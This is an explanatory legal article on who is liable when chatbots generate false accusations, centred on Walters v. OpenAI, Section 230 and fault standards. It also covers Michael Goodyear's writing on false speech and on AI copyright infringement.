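# Michael Goodyear and Liability for Defamatory Chatbot Outputs

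## What defamation law requires and what Goodyear has published

Michael P. Goodyear is an associate professor at New York Law School who writes about copyright, trademark and people's legal control over their own likeness. He also writes about who is liable when someone uses a new technology to violate those rights, and some of his recent work concerns generative AI. Chatbots sometimes generate false accusations against real people. This related problem has reached the courts, but it is unclear whom those people can sue.

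Chatbot output can include false accusations of serious crimes. Wang and Musser, in *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?*, describe ChatGPT output that falsely claimed an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery. Another output described a reporter who covered court cases about the abuse of minors as a child molester, and a search engine running on the language model GPT-4 confused a professor with a convicted terrorist who had a similar name. A false statement that a language model generates as if it were fact is usually called a hallucination. Companies train these models to predict the next word, so a model is likely to produce something plausible even when its training data doesn't contain the answer.

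In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot about Anna Berg, a school bookkeeper, and it falsely answers that a court convicted her of embezzlement in 2019. Berg might consider suing the developer (the company that built the chatbot and offers it to the public), the user whose prompt produced the answer, or somebody who repeats it. A reporter can easily be both the user and the person who repeats the answer. *Defamation in the AI Age* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a reporter who asks an AI platform about a college football player. The answer includes an arrest for suspected drunk driving and an accusation of cheating in high school, and the reporter puts both in the article without checking either.

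### The elements of a claim

Defamation is a false statement of fact about a person, communicated to someone else, that harms the person's reputation. The details vary between US states, but Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* lists the standard elements a plaintiff has to prove: that the statement was one of fact, that it was false and defamatory, that it reached a third party, that the defendant was at fault, and that damage followed.

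Falsity gives Berg no trouble. Whether the chatbot's sentence counts as a statement of *fact* is less certain, because a claim fails if no reasonable reader would take the words as conveying actual facts, as AEI explains. That rule normally protects jokes and wild exaggeration. A developer can try to stretch it to cover chatbots by pointing to the warnings on the screen and to what the particular user knew about the system's reliability. (One court has accepted such an argument: the Georgia court that ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* in May 2025 gave it as one of three independent grounds, according to Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*.)

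In defamation law, publication means communicating the statement to at least one person other than its subject. The chatbot's answer about Berg is not published if she types in her own name and nobody else sees it, but it is if a prospective employer types in her name and reads the answer. Identifying the publisher is harder. Bloomberg Government observes that the traditional framework presumes an identifiable human speaker, so a court faced with AI output has to decide whether to treat the system's owner, developer or deployer as the publisher.

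The user who asked about Berg and read the reply looks fairly safe, having communicated nothing false to anyone. That changes if the user passes the accusation on, because under the old common-law rule, a person who repeats a defamatory statement publishes it afresh. Having got the statement from a chatbot is no defence in itself. In *Defamation by AI*, Fuller (2026) writes that even if courts keep rejecting claims against AI companies, there could still be an explosion of claims against people who republish hallucinated content.

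Fault is the degree of blame that the plaintiff must prove. Because Berg is a private person, she will usually need to show only negligence, the failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken. Against the developer, that means she need not find an employee who saw the sentence about embezzlement. She can argue about how the company built and ran the product, including how it tested the model for invented criminal records, whether it fitted filters against them, what it told users, and what it did with complaints. It is hard to establish what a reasonable developer would have done, though, because the industry is young and has little settled custom to compare with. Her case against a reporter who printed the story is much simpler, because the reporter could have checked whether she had been convicted and didn't.

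Now suppose that the same chatbot produces the same sentence, but Berg is the state treasurer. As a public official, she must prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term does not refer to spite. The Supreme Court set this rule for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964 and later extended it to public figures. Berg must also meet a higher standard of proof, clear and convincing evidence, as Daily Journal's *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights* notes. Since *St. Amant v. Thompson* in 1968, proving recklessness has required evidence that the defendant in fact had serious doubts about whether the statement was true, so extreme carelessness is not enough.

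That is a bad fit for a claim against a developer. Reason's *The A.I. Defamation Cases Are Here* notes that no one at OpenAI knew about the particular false statements in the *Walters* suit, at least unless Walters had notified the company. If the treasurer sends the developer a copy of the output and proof that no such conviction exists, and the chatbot keeps generating the accusation, then someone at the company knows it is false. Without such a notice, she has to argue that knowing the model hallucinates *in general* amounts to reckless disregard of whether this particular statement is true, which is a much harder argument to win. If the reporter sincerely believed the chatbot, publishing the story was negligent but probably not reckless in the legal sense. A reporter who searched the court records, found nothing and ran the story anyway faces a far greater risk of liability.

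The Reason article adds that even a private plaintiff must prove actual malice if she cannot show actual damages. Berg, the bookkeeper, could therefore face much the same burden as the treasurer if the prospective employer disbelieved the chatbot and hired her anyway. Many chatbot cases are probably like this, with a single user who reads the output, doubts it, and does nothing. Even then, Fuller points out, a successful defence can be a financial burden, because disputes over negligence and actual malice often require expensive discovery (the pre-trial exchange of documents and testimony).

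### Section 230 and whose information it is

An online company sued over a defamatory statement will normally first invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Its key sentence, which *Right of Publicity as "Intellectual Property"* (2022) reproduces, forbids treating the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". The defense therefore depends on whether the statement came from someone other than the company.

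Section 230 grew out of libel suits. Defamation law had long distinguished publishers, which choose what to publish and are liable for it, from distributors such as bookshops, which are liable only if they "knew or had reason to know" of the defamatory statement, in the wording Francis quotes. It was unclear which category online services belonged to. *Common Law Notice-and-Takedown* (Goodyear 2025), a study of how platforms handle trademark complaints, describes how courts and Congress responded. In *Cubby v. CompuServe*, a federal court held that a service that did not review its users' content was not liable for it, because it had no reason to know what the content was. Four years later, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a New York court held that a bulletin-board operator that curated its users' posts was akin to a publisher and could be liable for an alleged libel in one of them. A company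 could therefore protect itself by not reviewing what its users posted. Congress disliked that result and passed Section 230 the following year.

The first big test of Section 230 was *Zeran v. America Online*, a useful comparison with chatbots because it also involved a fabrication about a real person. Somebody posted advertisements on an AOL bulletin board for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing, telling buyers to call Zeran's home number and ask for "Ken." Zeran received many angry messages, including death threats, and sued AOL for taking too long to remove the posts. He lost because, as Goodyear recounts, the appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL even if it had notice that the content was defamatory. Courts across the country followed that ruling, and the statute now blocks many other kinds of claims besides defamation.

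But someone other than AOL wrote the posts about Zeran, and it is less clear who wrote the sentence about Anna Berg. If a chatbot reproduces a libel from someone's blog word for word, the developer can at least argue that the blogger provided the information. If a user tells the chatbot to write that Berg is an embezzler, the user looks like the provider. In the case as first described, however, the user asked an innocent question and no one had ever accused Berg of anything, so it is hard to see who "another" provider could be.

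Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, told *The Washington Post* in 2023, in remarks that Reason quotes, that a company gets immunity only if it did not contribute to creating or developing the content, so when ChatGPT creates the content "Section 230 will not be a defense". Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* reaches the same conclusion from case law. In *Roommates.com*, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a platform loses its protection when it "materially contributes" to the content, as that platform had by making users disclose protected characteristics through a drop-down menu. A chatbot that composes the whole sentence contributes much more than a menu does. The article adds that courts had stretched immunity to cover terrorist recruitment material and false dating profiles, but only where a third party had generated the speech, and that no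 court had yet explicitly extended it to AI output.

There is still room for doubt. Reason asks whether the developer is responsible for content merely because its AI created it, which is a separate question from whether Section 230 applies. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2024), which argues against blanket immunity for AI, finds that any Section 230 analysis depends closely on a system's technical details. That seems right, since a tool that mostly copies extracts from web pages is closer to AOL than one that composes freely, and a search engine that summarises its results does some of each. OpenAI could have pressed the Section 230 issue in *Walters* but relied on ordinary defamation law, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* notes, so that case did not resolve it.

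The statute protects a "user" of an interactive computer service as well as a provider. Somebody who pastes the chatbot's accusation into an online forum might therefore argue that the information came from another provider, the developer. If that worked, the same argument that exposes the developer to liability would also protect the person who spread the false accusation.

### Goodyear's career and his writing on false speech

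Goodyear worked on liability for other people's content before he became an academic. He took his law degree at the University of Michigan in 2020 and then practised at the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges. According to Lawfare's profile, *Michael Goodyear*, he represented leading social media and e-commerce platforms there on intellectual property and related risks arising from user-generated content. Engelberg Center's *Michael Goodyear* lists Meta, Alibaba, eBay and Pinterest among the clients he counselled. From 2023 to 2025 he was a fellow of that centre, which studies innovation law at New York University, and he taught at the university's law school as an acting assistant professor before moving to New York Law School.

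His early writing includes two pieces on false speech. In *Inherent Powers and the Limits of Public Health Fake News*, Goodyear (2020) argues that the federal government could regulate falsehoods about COVID-19 under powers that belong to any sovereign nation. The second piece, *Priam's Folly*, is closer to defamation and concerns *United States v. Alvarez*, the 2012 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military honours. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had falsely said at a meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. The leading opinion held that the First Amendment has no general exception for false statements, and relied on true speech to defeat false speech. Goodyear (2021) argues that this reliance no longer makes sense because algorithms select what online readers see, so the correction often never reaches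 the people who saw the lie. One of his examples is a London restaurant that nearly went out of business after a "prank" news site published a story claiming it sold human meat.

*Alvarez* did not change defamation law, because the case was about falsity alone and defamation also requires harm to someone. Goodyear therefore includes existing exceptions to the First Amendment among the possible remedies for fake news, and notes that fake news about particular individuals could count as defamation. A footnote there quotes the actual-malice rule from *Sullivan*. He says nothing else about defamation in the essay, including how to prove actual malice or whether the rule is a good one. He was writing about people who make up stories, more than a year before ChatGPT existed.

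As of December 2026, Goodyear has no known article devoted to defamation by chatbots, and no known published view on *Walters v. OpenAI* or on what fault a plaintiff should have to prove against an AI developer. NYU students wrote the Wang and Musser piece, though its appearance on the Engelberg Center's website could mislead a reader into connecting it with him.

Two bodies of Goodyear's work bear on the question. In 2024 he wrote about copyright infringement by generative AI and asked whether the user or the developer causes the infringing output, which resembles the question of who counts as the publisher in Berg's case. His work from 2025 and 2026 deals with platforms, reputation and deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic depictions of real people. *Dignity and Deepfakes* (Goodyear, 2026) counts defamation among the claims that match the harm well but do little to stop deepfakes from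 spreading online, largely because Section 230 protects the platforms that host them.

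## Walters v. OpenAI and the fault of AI developers, 2023 to 2025

*Walters v. OpenAI* appears to have been the first lawsuit over defamatory chatbot output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio programmes and calls himself "the loudest voice in America fighting for gun rights." ChatGPT generated the false statement about him for a single reader, Frederick Riehl, who edits the gun-rights website AmmoLand.com and had been Walters's friend for more than a decade. Riehl also sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation for which Walters was a media spokesman.

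### The invented complaint

On 3 May 2023 the foundation sued Bob Ferguson, then attorney general of Washington State, over his office's investigation of it. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs what Riehl did that day from the chat logs and his testimony. This is one side's account, but the parties disagreed mainly about what Riehl believed, and much less about what he typed. He already had the foundation's press release and a copy of the complaint. He pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. Then he opened a new chat and pasted in only the complaint's web address. The version he was using, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no internet connection, and it first replied that it could not retrieve documents.

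Riehl entered the address again, and ChatGPT generated a summary of a different lawsuit, about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. When he asked once more whether it could read the document, ChatGPT's reply was yes and named Mark Walters as the treasurer. According to *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025), ChatGPT eventually produced the full text of a complaint, *Gottlieb v. Walters*, in which the foundation's founder, Alan Gottlieb, accused Walters of taking its money and manipulating records to hide it. No such case exists, and Walters had never been the treasurer.

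Riehl searched online for the accusation and found nothing. The case number on the complaint belonged to an unrelated case. He asked ChatGPT for news reports, and it replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021. Finally he called Gottlieb, who told him the story was "completely made up, crazy, never happened." Riehl established this in about an hour and a half, as ABA Journal reports, and he never published the accusation. The next day he and Walters each entered the same prompts and could not get ChatGPT to repeat the accusation.

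Throughout the chat, a line under the text box warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." OpenAI's terms of use contained a similar warning, and Riehl had accepted them twice on the same day in January, when he opened his account and when he began paying for the service. He admitted that ChatGPT had given him "flat-out fictional" answers before.

Walters sued on 5 June 2023 without first telling OpenAI about the error. OpenAI moved the case to a federal court, which sent it back to the Georgia court, where OpenAI asked for it to be dismissed. OpenAI argued, among other things, that nobody had published anything because ChatGPT was only "a private drafting tool" whose output belonged to the user, according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*. In January 2024, Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case. The Superior Court of Gwinnett County's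 *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* gives no reasons. In *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*, the law professor Eugene Volokh presumed that the judge agreed with much of Walters's response, but a court at that stage must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the refusal settled very little.

OpenAI tried again in November 2024, after both sides had exchanged documents and taken testimony. It asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on the ground that no important fact is in dispute. Cason granted it on 19 May 2025 for three reasons, each enough on its own to end the case.

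### The reasonable reader and the disclaimers

Cason first held that ChatGPT's output was not defamatory because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood it as stating actual facts. The order, which Goldman quotes at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, relies on the repeated disclaimers, Riehl's earlier experience of fictional answers, and the foundation having filed its lawsuit after ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff. The technology lawyer Yaron Dori notes that Cason also cited expert testimony that Riehl's "Prompt Engineering techniques" and his decision to ignore the warnings contributed to the false output.

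She also relied on a finding that Riehl had not believed the accusation. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary of the case, treats this as something he admitted, but his testimony was less clear. He said he knew at once that the output did not describe the complaint he had asked about. But Walters cites passages in which Riehl called the accusation "very convincing," said "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point," and testified that he did not know it was false until he spoke to Gottlieb. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that Riehl at one point suspected ChatGPT of having found some other, real lawsuit against Walters in files that were not public, but answers that no reasonable user could have thought so. A judge considering summary judgment has to view the facts in the light most favourable to the party opposing it, so the finding about Riehl's belief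 looks like a weak part of the ruling.

Cason also wrote that a reasonable user like Riehl would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it," but a person who sets out to verify an accusation has surely understood it as a claim of fact. Nor does verification always help the person accused. If an employer reads that Anna Berg, the bookkeeper in the earlier example, has a conviction for embezzlement and orders a two-week search of court records to check, Berg could lose the job to someone else before the search is finished.

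Goldman, a law professor, calls Walters's lawsuit "terrible," but he points out that if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, "this litigation genre is moot." Any developer can easily add similar disclaimers.

Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, had argued eight months before the ruling that disclaimers should not have this effect. A user may waive the right to sue by accepting the terms of use, but cannot waive the rights of the person the output is about. Admitting uncertainty does not normally excuse an accusation either. A newspaper that calls a named man a child molester is not protected by adding that the report might be inaccurate, and someone who repeats a rumour can be liable even though everybody knows rumours are unreliable. Volokh accepts that labelling a text as fiction can make a difference, because fiction makes no factual claim,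 but AI companies do not describe their chatbots that way and instead advertise accuracy and high exam scores. Walters made much the same point in his brief, comparing OpenAI to the neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but…."

AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) defends the result by arguing that it encourages companies to warn their users and encourages journalists to check what a chatbot produces. The point about journalists is good. But a warning costs companies almost nothing, and it protects Berg only if the person reading about her acts on it.

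The ruling can be read more narrowly, as resting only partly on the general disclaimers. Riehl had the real complaint, he knew that Walters had never been treasurer, and ChatGPT had indicated that it could not open the document. An employer looking up a stranger has none of those clues and sees only the disclaimer under the text box. Volokh notes that libel law usually considers a statement's effect on an average lay reader, not an expert, so a court could follow Cason's reasoning about a reader "in Riehl's position" and still find for Berg. Tedone observes that Cason set no general test for AI users, and expects Cason's assumption about what users believe to become harder to sustain as users trust chatbots more.

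### Negligence, actual malice and industry practice

Cason's second ground was fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate. She answered that this would be strict liability, meaning liability regardless of care, and that no company could operate a language model under such a rule. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and he had none. OpenAI had an expert, Christopher Jules White, who described its efforts to reduce hallucination as "industry-leading," and Walters did not try to rebut him. Walters asserted in his brief that OpenAI had not denied being negligent, although OpenAI devoted a section of its own brief to arguing that his claim would fail under a negligence standard. The finding therefore reflects Walters's handling of the case at least as much as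 OpenAI's conduct, and another plaintiff with a good expert might do better.

Goldman worries about this part of the ruling because it measures OpenAI against industry practice. OpenAI is large enough to set that practice, so it will probably always meet the standard, while a smaller developer without its resources might not. He adds that disputes about what the industry is, and what its standards are, raise expensive questions of fact. His objection seems right if the test is only whether a company does as much as the market leader. It is weaker if a plaintiff can win by identifying a workable precaution that the leader neglected, and nothing in Cason's reasoning clearly rules that out.

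Cason also held that Walters was a public figure, citing his statement that his programme attracts 1.2 million listeners for each 15-minute segment, so Walters had to prove actual malice. Walters had objected that he was at most a public figure for particular controversies, and that there was no controversy about embezzlement at the foundation until ChatGPT made one up. His objection has merit in other cases too, because chatbots often invent the whole affair when they hallucinate, and it would be odd if a developer gained the protection of the actual-malice rule from a scandal that exists only in its product's output.

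Walters argued that OpenAI's disclaimers showed actual malice, because a company that kept warning people that ChatGPT produced falsehoods knew that it was spreading them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said publicly that he trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth." According to AEI, Cason instead required evidence that someone at OpenAI was aware that this particular output was probably false. No employee reads an answer before the user does, so a public figure will almost never be able to meet that standard the first time a chatbot generates an accusation.

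Goldman reads the order as implying that a developer that takes steps against hallucination can never have acted with actual malice. Such a rule would go further than the case required. A company might spend heavily on reducing errors overall and still ignore a letter proving that a particular output is false.

### Damages

The remaining ground, damages, depends most on the facts. Walters conceded at his deposition that he had suffered no actual damages. OpenAI had also obtained text messages in which he celebrated the "massive publicity" that the lawsuit had brought him. He could not get punitive damages, because Georgia law requires a plaintiff to ask for a retraction first and he had not done so. (He replied that a retraction would have been pointless, since the only reader already knew that the story was false.)

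That left presumed damages, which a court can sometimes award without proof of harm when the false statement accuses someone of a crime. Cason refused them because Walters had admitted that he was not harmed, and because the accusation involved a matter of public concern, for which presumed damages require actual malice. Walters relied on *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders*, a 1985 case in which the Supreme Court held that a false report sent to five subscribers was not a matter of public concern, whereas ChatGPT's output had gone to only one person. The argument failed for Walters, a nationally known activist, but it would be considerably stronger for Berg, whose alleged embezzlement is not a matter of public concern.

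Many private plaintiffs would still struggle. John Goldberg, a Harvard tort scholar quoted in Volokh's *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, thinks that someone who can prove they lost a job because of a hallucination has a strong claim. Someone who hears from a friend that a chatbot generates an accusation, but cannot find out who else has seen it, would find it hard to win. Goldberg does not think that disclaimers defeat liability, but he expects them to make judges and some juries sceptical that the output caused any harm. This gives disclaimers a smaller role than Cason did, and probably a more sensible one, because a plaintiff could still show that the reader believed the accusation and acted on it.

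### Competing tests of fault

Cason ruled that a developer's general knowledge of hallucinations is not enough for fault. She said much less about what would be enough. A trial court's decision does not bind other courts, so they can choose among several proposals.

Volokh's rule depends on notice, as in the earlier example of the treasurer who sends the developer proof that the accusation is false. If the developer then fails to take reasonable steps and the chatbot generates the falsehood again, Volokh thinks that would likely establish actual malice. His rule fits the existing definition of actual malice, but it would not have helped Walters, who gave no notice before suing and had no evidence that the chatbot repeated the falsehood. It also gives a public figure no remedy for the first instance, and it depends on the victim finding out, which may not happen when the output appears only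 in a stranger's private chat.

The leading proposal for negligence borrows from product liability, the law on who pays when a defective product injures someone. Nina Brown's article *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023), whose introduction appears in Reason's *Journal of Free Speech Law*, begins with the difficulty of finding a guilty state of mind when no human chose the words. Brown suggests using product liability as a separate claim or as a way to assess fault within a defamation claim. A chatbot's design could be defective if it made the chatbot likely to generate defamatory statements. Volokh also accepts the analogy for negligence. The plaintiff would have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risk, and he expects much argument about which designs were available and how well they worked.

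The Technology Law and Policy Clinic at NYU School of Law developed this approach in an amicus brief, a submission by someone who is not a party to the case, filed in *Walters* in December 2024. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic* (Musser, Wang and Karr, 2024) supported neither side. Goodyear, then teaching at NYU, did not co-write it. The brief argued that OpenAI's position on disclaimers would give AI companies blanket immunity, and that Walters's position would make it negligent to release any language model, since many computer scientists believe that developers can reduce hallucination but not eliminate it.

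Musser and colleagues would judge a developer's choices before release by the rules on product design, including what data to train the model on, how much computing power to use, and how to adjust its behaviour with further training. The plaintiff would have to identify an alternative that was feasible and marketable when the company designed the model. Their examples include training on answers that people have marked as helpful and OpenAI's 2024 o1 model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. Leaving out a measure that has become normal in the industry is evidence of negligence, much as skipping the checks other newspapers make counts against a newspaper.

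Causation would be hard to prove. The brief raises the question of whether Walters had identified a design decision that would have prevented the specific output about him. If Berg showed that a different training method would have cut invented criminal records by a third, she would have shown that the developer could have done better, but not that the method would probably have prevented the one about her.

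The brief applies agency law, which covers people and companies that act through others, to the period after release. An employer can be liable for supervising an employee carelessly, and Musser and colleagues compare this to a developer that fails to monitor its chatbot, filter harmful output or cut off users who abuse it. They note that Microsoft has likened language models to enthusiastic and knowledgeable employees who lack judgment. Causation is easier to show here, at least after a complaint. OpenAI filtered out ChatGPT's false claim that the Australian mayor was a convicted briber after he threatened to sue, which suggests that a company can stop a specific statement once it knows about it. If a user deliberately gets around the filters, whether the company had enough control would be a question of fact.

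OpenAI had argued that a plaintiff must identify specific people at the company who acted with actual malice. Musser and colleagues respond that the employees who design or monitor a system can be responsible for its output even if none of them saw the sentence in question. They describe two situations in which a court could infer actual malice. In one, a developer trains a model on 4chan, an internet forum notorious for false stories about politicians, knowing what the data contains. In the other, a company receives credible notice of a repeated falsehood, could filter it, and does nothing. They compare the second situation to *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton*, in which a newspaper refused to listen to tapes that would have undermined its story. The second situation is close to Volokh's rule, but explicitly requires that the company could have blocked the statement.

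Cason agreed with the brief that general awareness of hallucination does not prove negligence, but she gave the disclaimers far more weight than the clinic had wanted. In its *Order Unsealing Records* (2025), the Superior Court of Gwinnett County granted the clinic's separate request to open the sealed part of the record to the public, after a hearing in April at which neither party objected.

In *Inevitable Errors*, Lidsky and Daves (2025) are more protective of developers. They argue that some hallucinations are inevitable and a few even desirable, and that defamation law should leave "breathing space" for them, as it does for certain human mistakes. In return, a developer would have to warn users how common hallucinations are and keep search records for a limited time. A developer that did both would count as a distributor, like a bookshop. Users who carelessly spread a hallucination would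 be treated like incompetent or unscrupulous journalists.

The duty to keep records is attractive because it directly addresses Goldberg's uphill battle. Berg could find out whether anyone had asked about her and what they read. The warnings would also serve a different purpose than in *Walters*. They would be part of what a developer owes in exchange for protection, and a court would not have to pretend that nobody believes chatbot output. Since a distributor's liability depends on what it knows, the proposal would probably work much like Volokh's notice rule in practice. The comparison with a bookshop is strained, though, because bookshops don't write the books they sell.

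## Goodyear in 2024 on whether the user or the developer causes an AI output

Riehl's prompts and OpenAI's system together produced the accusation that Mark Walters had embezzled money, but neither Riehl nor OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to make it. Copyright lawyers face a similar problem when a generative AI system produces something very close to a protected work that nobody asked it to copy. In *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?*, Goodyear (2024) makes the unusual proposal that courts treat the AI system itself as the infringer.

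Goodyear's three-page essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology* begins with a hypothetical student, Shane, who asks Anthropic's chatbot Claude for lyrics to a love song for his boyfriend. Shane adds music and posts a recording of himself singing it to YouTube, where it gets 100,000 views. He doesn't know that the words resemble Taylor Swift's "Love Story." Copyright damages can reach $150,000, and Goodyear thinks Shane could owe tens of thousands of dollars. But Shane only asked for a generic love song, and Anthropic had no interest in supplying an infringing one and had probably taken precautions against it.

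### Who presses the button

For most of copyright's history it was easy to name the infringer, because people copied paintings and books by hand. Goodyear calls this corporeal infringement. Naming the infringer became harder once copying involved machines and several parties. When someone posts a pirated song online, their internet provider, the website, and the website's internet provider all have some part in it. In such cases, which Goodyear calls mechanical infringement, courts asked about volition, meaning who willed or caused the copying.

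An early example is *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom*, from 1995. The court held that an internet provider did not directly infringe when its system automatically stored material a user had posted, as National Law Review's *Could End Users of Generative AI Systems Face Copyright Infringement Liability* (2026) explains. In 2008 an appeals court applied the same idea to a remote video recorder in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings*. It thought volition came from "the person who actually presses the button" and not from whoever makes or owns the machine. Clarida (2025), in *Looking for "The Person Who Actually Presses the Button"*, calls the volition requirement indispensable to how courts now decide cases about websites and other automated systems.

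Volition matters so much because direct copyright infringement requires no fault. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) gives the example of George Harrison, whom a court held liable because "My Sweet Lord" had the melody of the Chiffons' "He's So Fine," even though he had copied it subconsciously. The volition requirement separates direct infringers, including those who meant no harm, from people who can be liable only indirectly, for their part in somebody else's infringement. A copy shop is a direct infringer if its staff make the copies, but not if customers work the photocopiers themselves.

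Shane's case is awkward for this test. He pressed the button, in a sense, but he never put "Love Story" on the glass.

### When the user or the developer is the cause

Goodyear calls copying by generative AI "artificial infringement" and thinks courts can keep using volition to deal with it. He accepts that a user who tried to get an infringing output, for instance by attacking the system's safeguards, probably caused the infringement. The developer may be the cause if its system is "almost guaranteed to infringe most of the time" because of bad intentions or poor design. But he thinks most cases are like Shane's. Many people take part in building and launching an AI system, most companies try to limit infringing outputs, and users usually neither want nor recognise them.

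A simpler rule would make either the developer or the user liable for every infringing output. Goodyear objects that this would depart from precedents under which a company isn't normally liable merely for offering a product with substantial lawful uses. He also expects it to deter new companies and entrench rich ones such as OpenAI and Meta, and he thinks it may not prevent much infringement because nobody controls the outputs precisely.

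Goodyear also relies on the US Copyright Office, which has refused to register copyright in AI-generated works because neither the developer nor the user has enough control over the expression. He infers that they also have too little control to be infringers. National Law Review considers a similar inference about users, and notes that the Copyright Office compares a person prompting an AI system to someone who hires an artist and gives general instructions. The inference looks weak, because courts require more for authorship than for infringement. For example, someone who photocopies a novel infringes even though they get no copyright in the photocopy.

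His standard for developers also seems too lenient. A system that copies protected lyrics once in a thousand requests is far from guaranteed to infringe, even if its developer left out a cheap filter that would have caught most of the copies. In *A Deep Look at Copyright's Volitional Conduct Doctrine and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Goranin explores how a developer's precautions might count in the volition analysis itself, which would let courts distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

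### The AI system as a legal person

Where no human clearly caused the copying, Goodyear would give the AI system legal personality, the status that lets a corporation bear liability in its own name. He argues that the developer provides the infrastructure and the user provides the prompt, but the system determines the expression, which neither of them can precisely predict or explain. He calls this personality a legal fiction and compares it to that of corporations and pet animals. Its purpose is to let courts hold the system liable for infringement, and he doesn't argue that AI systems deserve rights.

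An AI system has no money, so the copyright owner would have to collect from a person or a company. Goodyear would allow this through secondary liability, meaning liability for someone else's wrong. Under his proposed "notice-and-revision" test for developers, if Anthropic learned about Shane's lyrics, it would have to take steps to prevent similar infringements and could be liable if it did nothing. A developer or user who encouraged the system to infringe could also be liable. Goodyear opposes holding a developer liable for its AI system as an employer is for its staff, because the developer would then be liable for every infringement.

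Goodyear's fictional legal person has a technical use, even if humans pay anyway. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a work on machine learning that covers the same problem, points out that secondary liability requires a direct infringer, so if neither the user nor the service is one, both escape liability. Goodyear's legal person fills that gap. A court could instead find that the user and the service both infringed directly. The choice depends largely on policy and on which analogies the judge finds persuasive.

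This may not protect Shane from liability. He sang the song and posted the recording on YouTube, and copyright covers performing a work as well as reproducing it. Those acts were his own, whoever caused the lyrics, and his ignorance is no defence to a claim that requires no fault. Goodyear's essay deals with liability for the output and does not address what a user later does with it.

Goodyear later gave intent a larger role in his account of secondary liability. In *Infringing Information Architectures*, Goodyear (2025) argues that courts and Congress have long used intent to refine the doctrine as new technologies appeared. He defines intent as acting, or failing to act, after becoming aware of a particular alleged infringement, when that conduct is substantially certain to further it. A developer that ignored a notice about Shane's lyrics could well have intent in this sense.

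The Supreme Court has since made that position much harder to defend. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes the March 2026 decision in *Cox v. Sony*. A jury had awarded music companies $1 billion against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving subscribers after repeated reports that they were downloading music illegally. The Supreme Court threw out the verdict, holding that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, and that knowledge is not enough. Goodyear's rule about encouraging an AI system to infringe fits that standard, but notice-and-revision probably does not. A court might distinguish *Cox* because the company's customers did the infringing, whereas in Goodyear's scheme the developer's own product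 does. But the majority was unwilling to expand secondary liability beyond the Court's precedents, so that distinction may not help.

Copyright owners could still try vicarious liability, which doesn't require knowledge of the infringement. The defendant must profit directly from the infringement and be able to supervise the infringer. A developer can presumably supervise its own chatbot. Direct profit would be harder to show, because the appeals court found that Cox did not profit directly from infringement by charging a flat monthly fee, and many people pay for chatbots the same way or not at all.

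### Two replies to Goodyear

The magazine published two replies in its Winter 2025 issue, under the heading *AI and Copyright Law*, without an answer from Goodyear. In one, a clinical associate professor of management and analytics at New York University argues that responsibility should stay with the user, because an AI system is a tool and nobody has ever held a photocopier or a word processor liable for its misuse. The professor says Shane could have run the lyrics through plagiarism-detection software before posting them. Developers could help by building in automatic alerts, but the main duty would remain Shane's.

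This is reasonable advice to Shane, and "Love Story" is famous enough that a check would probably have worked. The photocopier comparison is weaker, because people using a photocopier can see what they are copying. Checking also protects people less when a chatbot defames them. Riehl did check, and a reader who never repeats the accusation may still act on it.

The other reply, from a law professor at the University of Texas, is more damaging. Legal personality lets a corporation pool resources, and it can represent interests that the law would otherwise ignore, but the professor sees no such purpose here. Making the AI system liable cannot change its behaviour or produce any money. The professor argues that it only limits the developer's liability to notice-and-revision, and calls it a "conceptual scarecrow." It would be better to argue openly about what developers owe.

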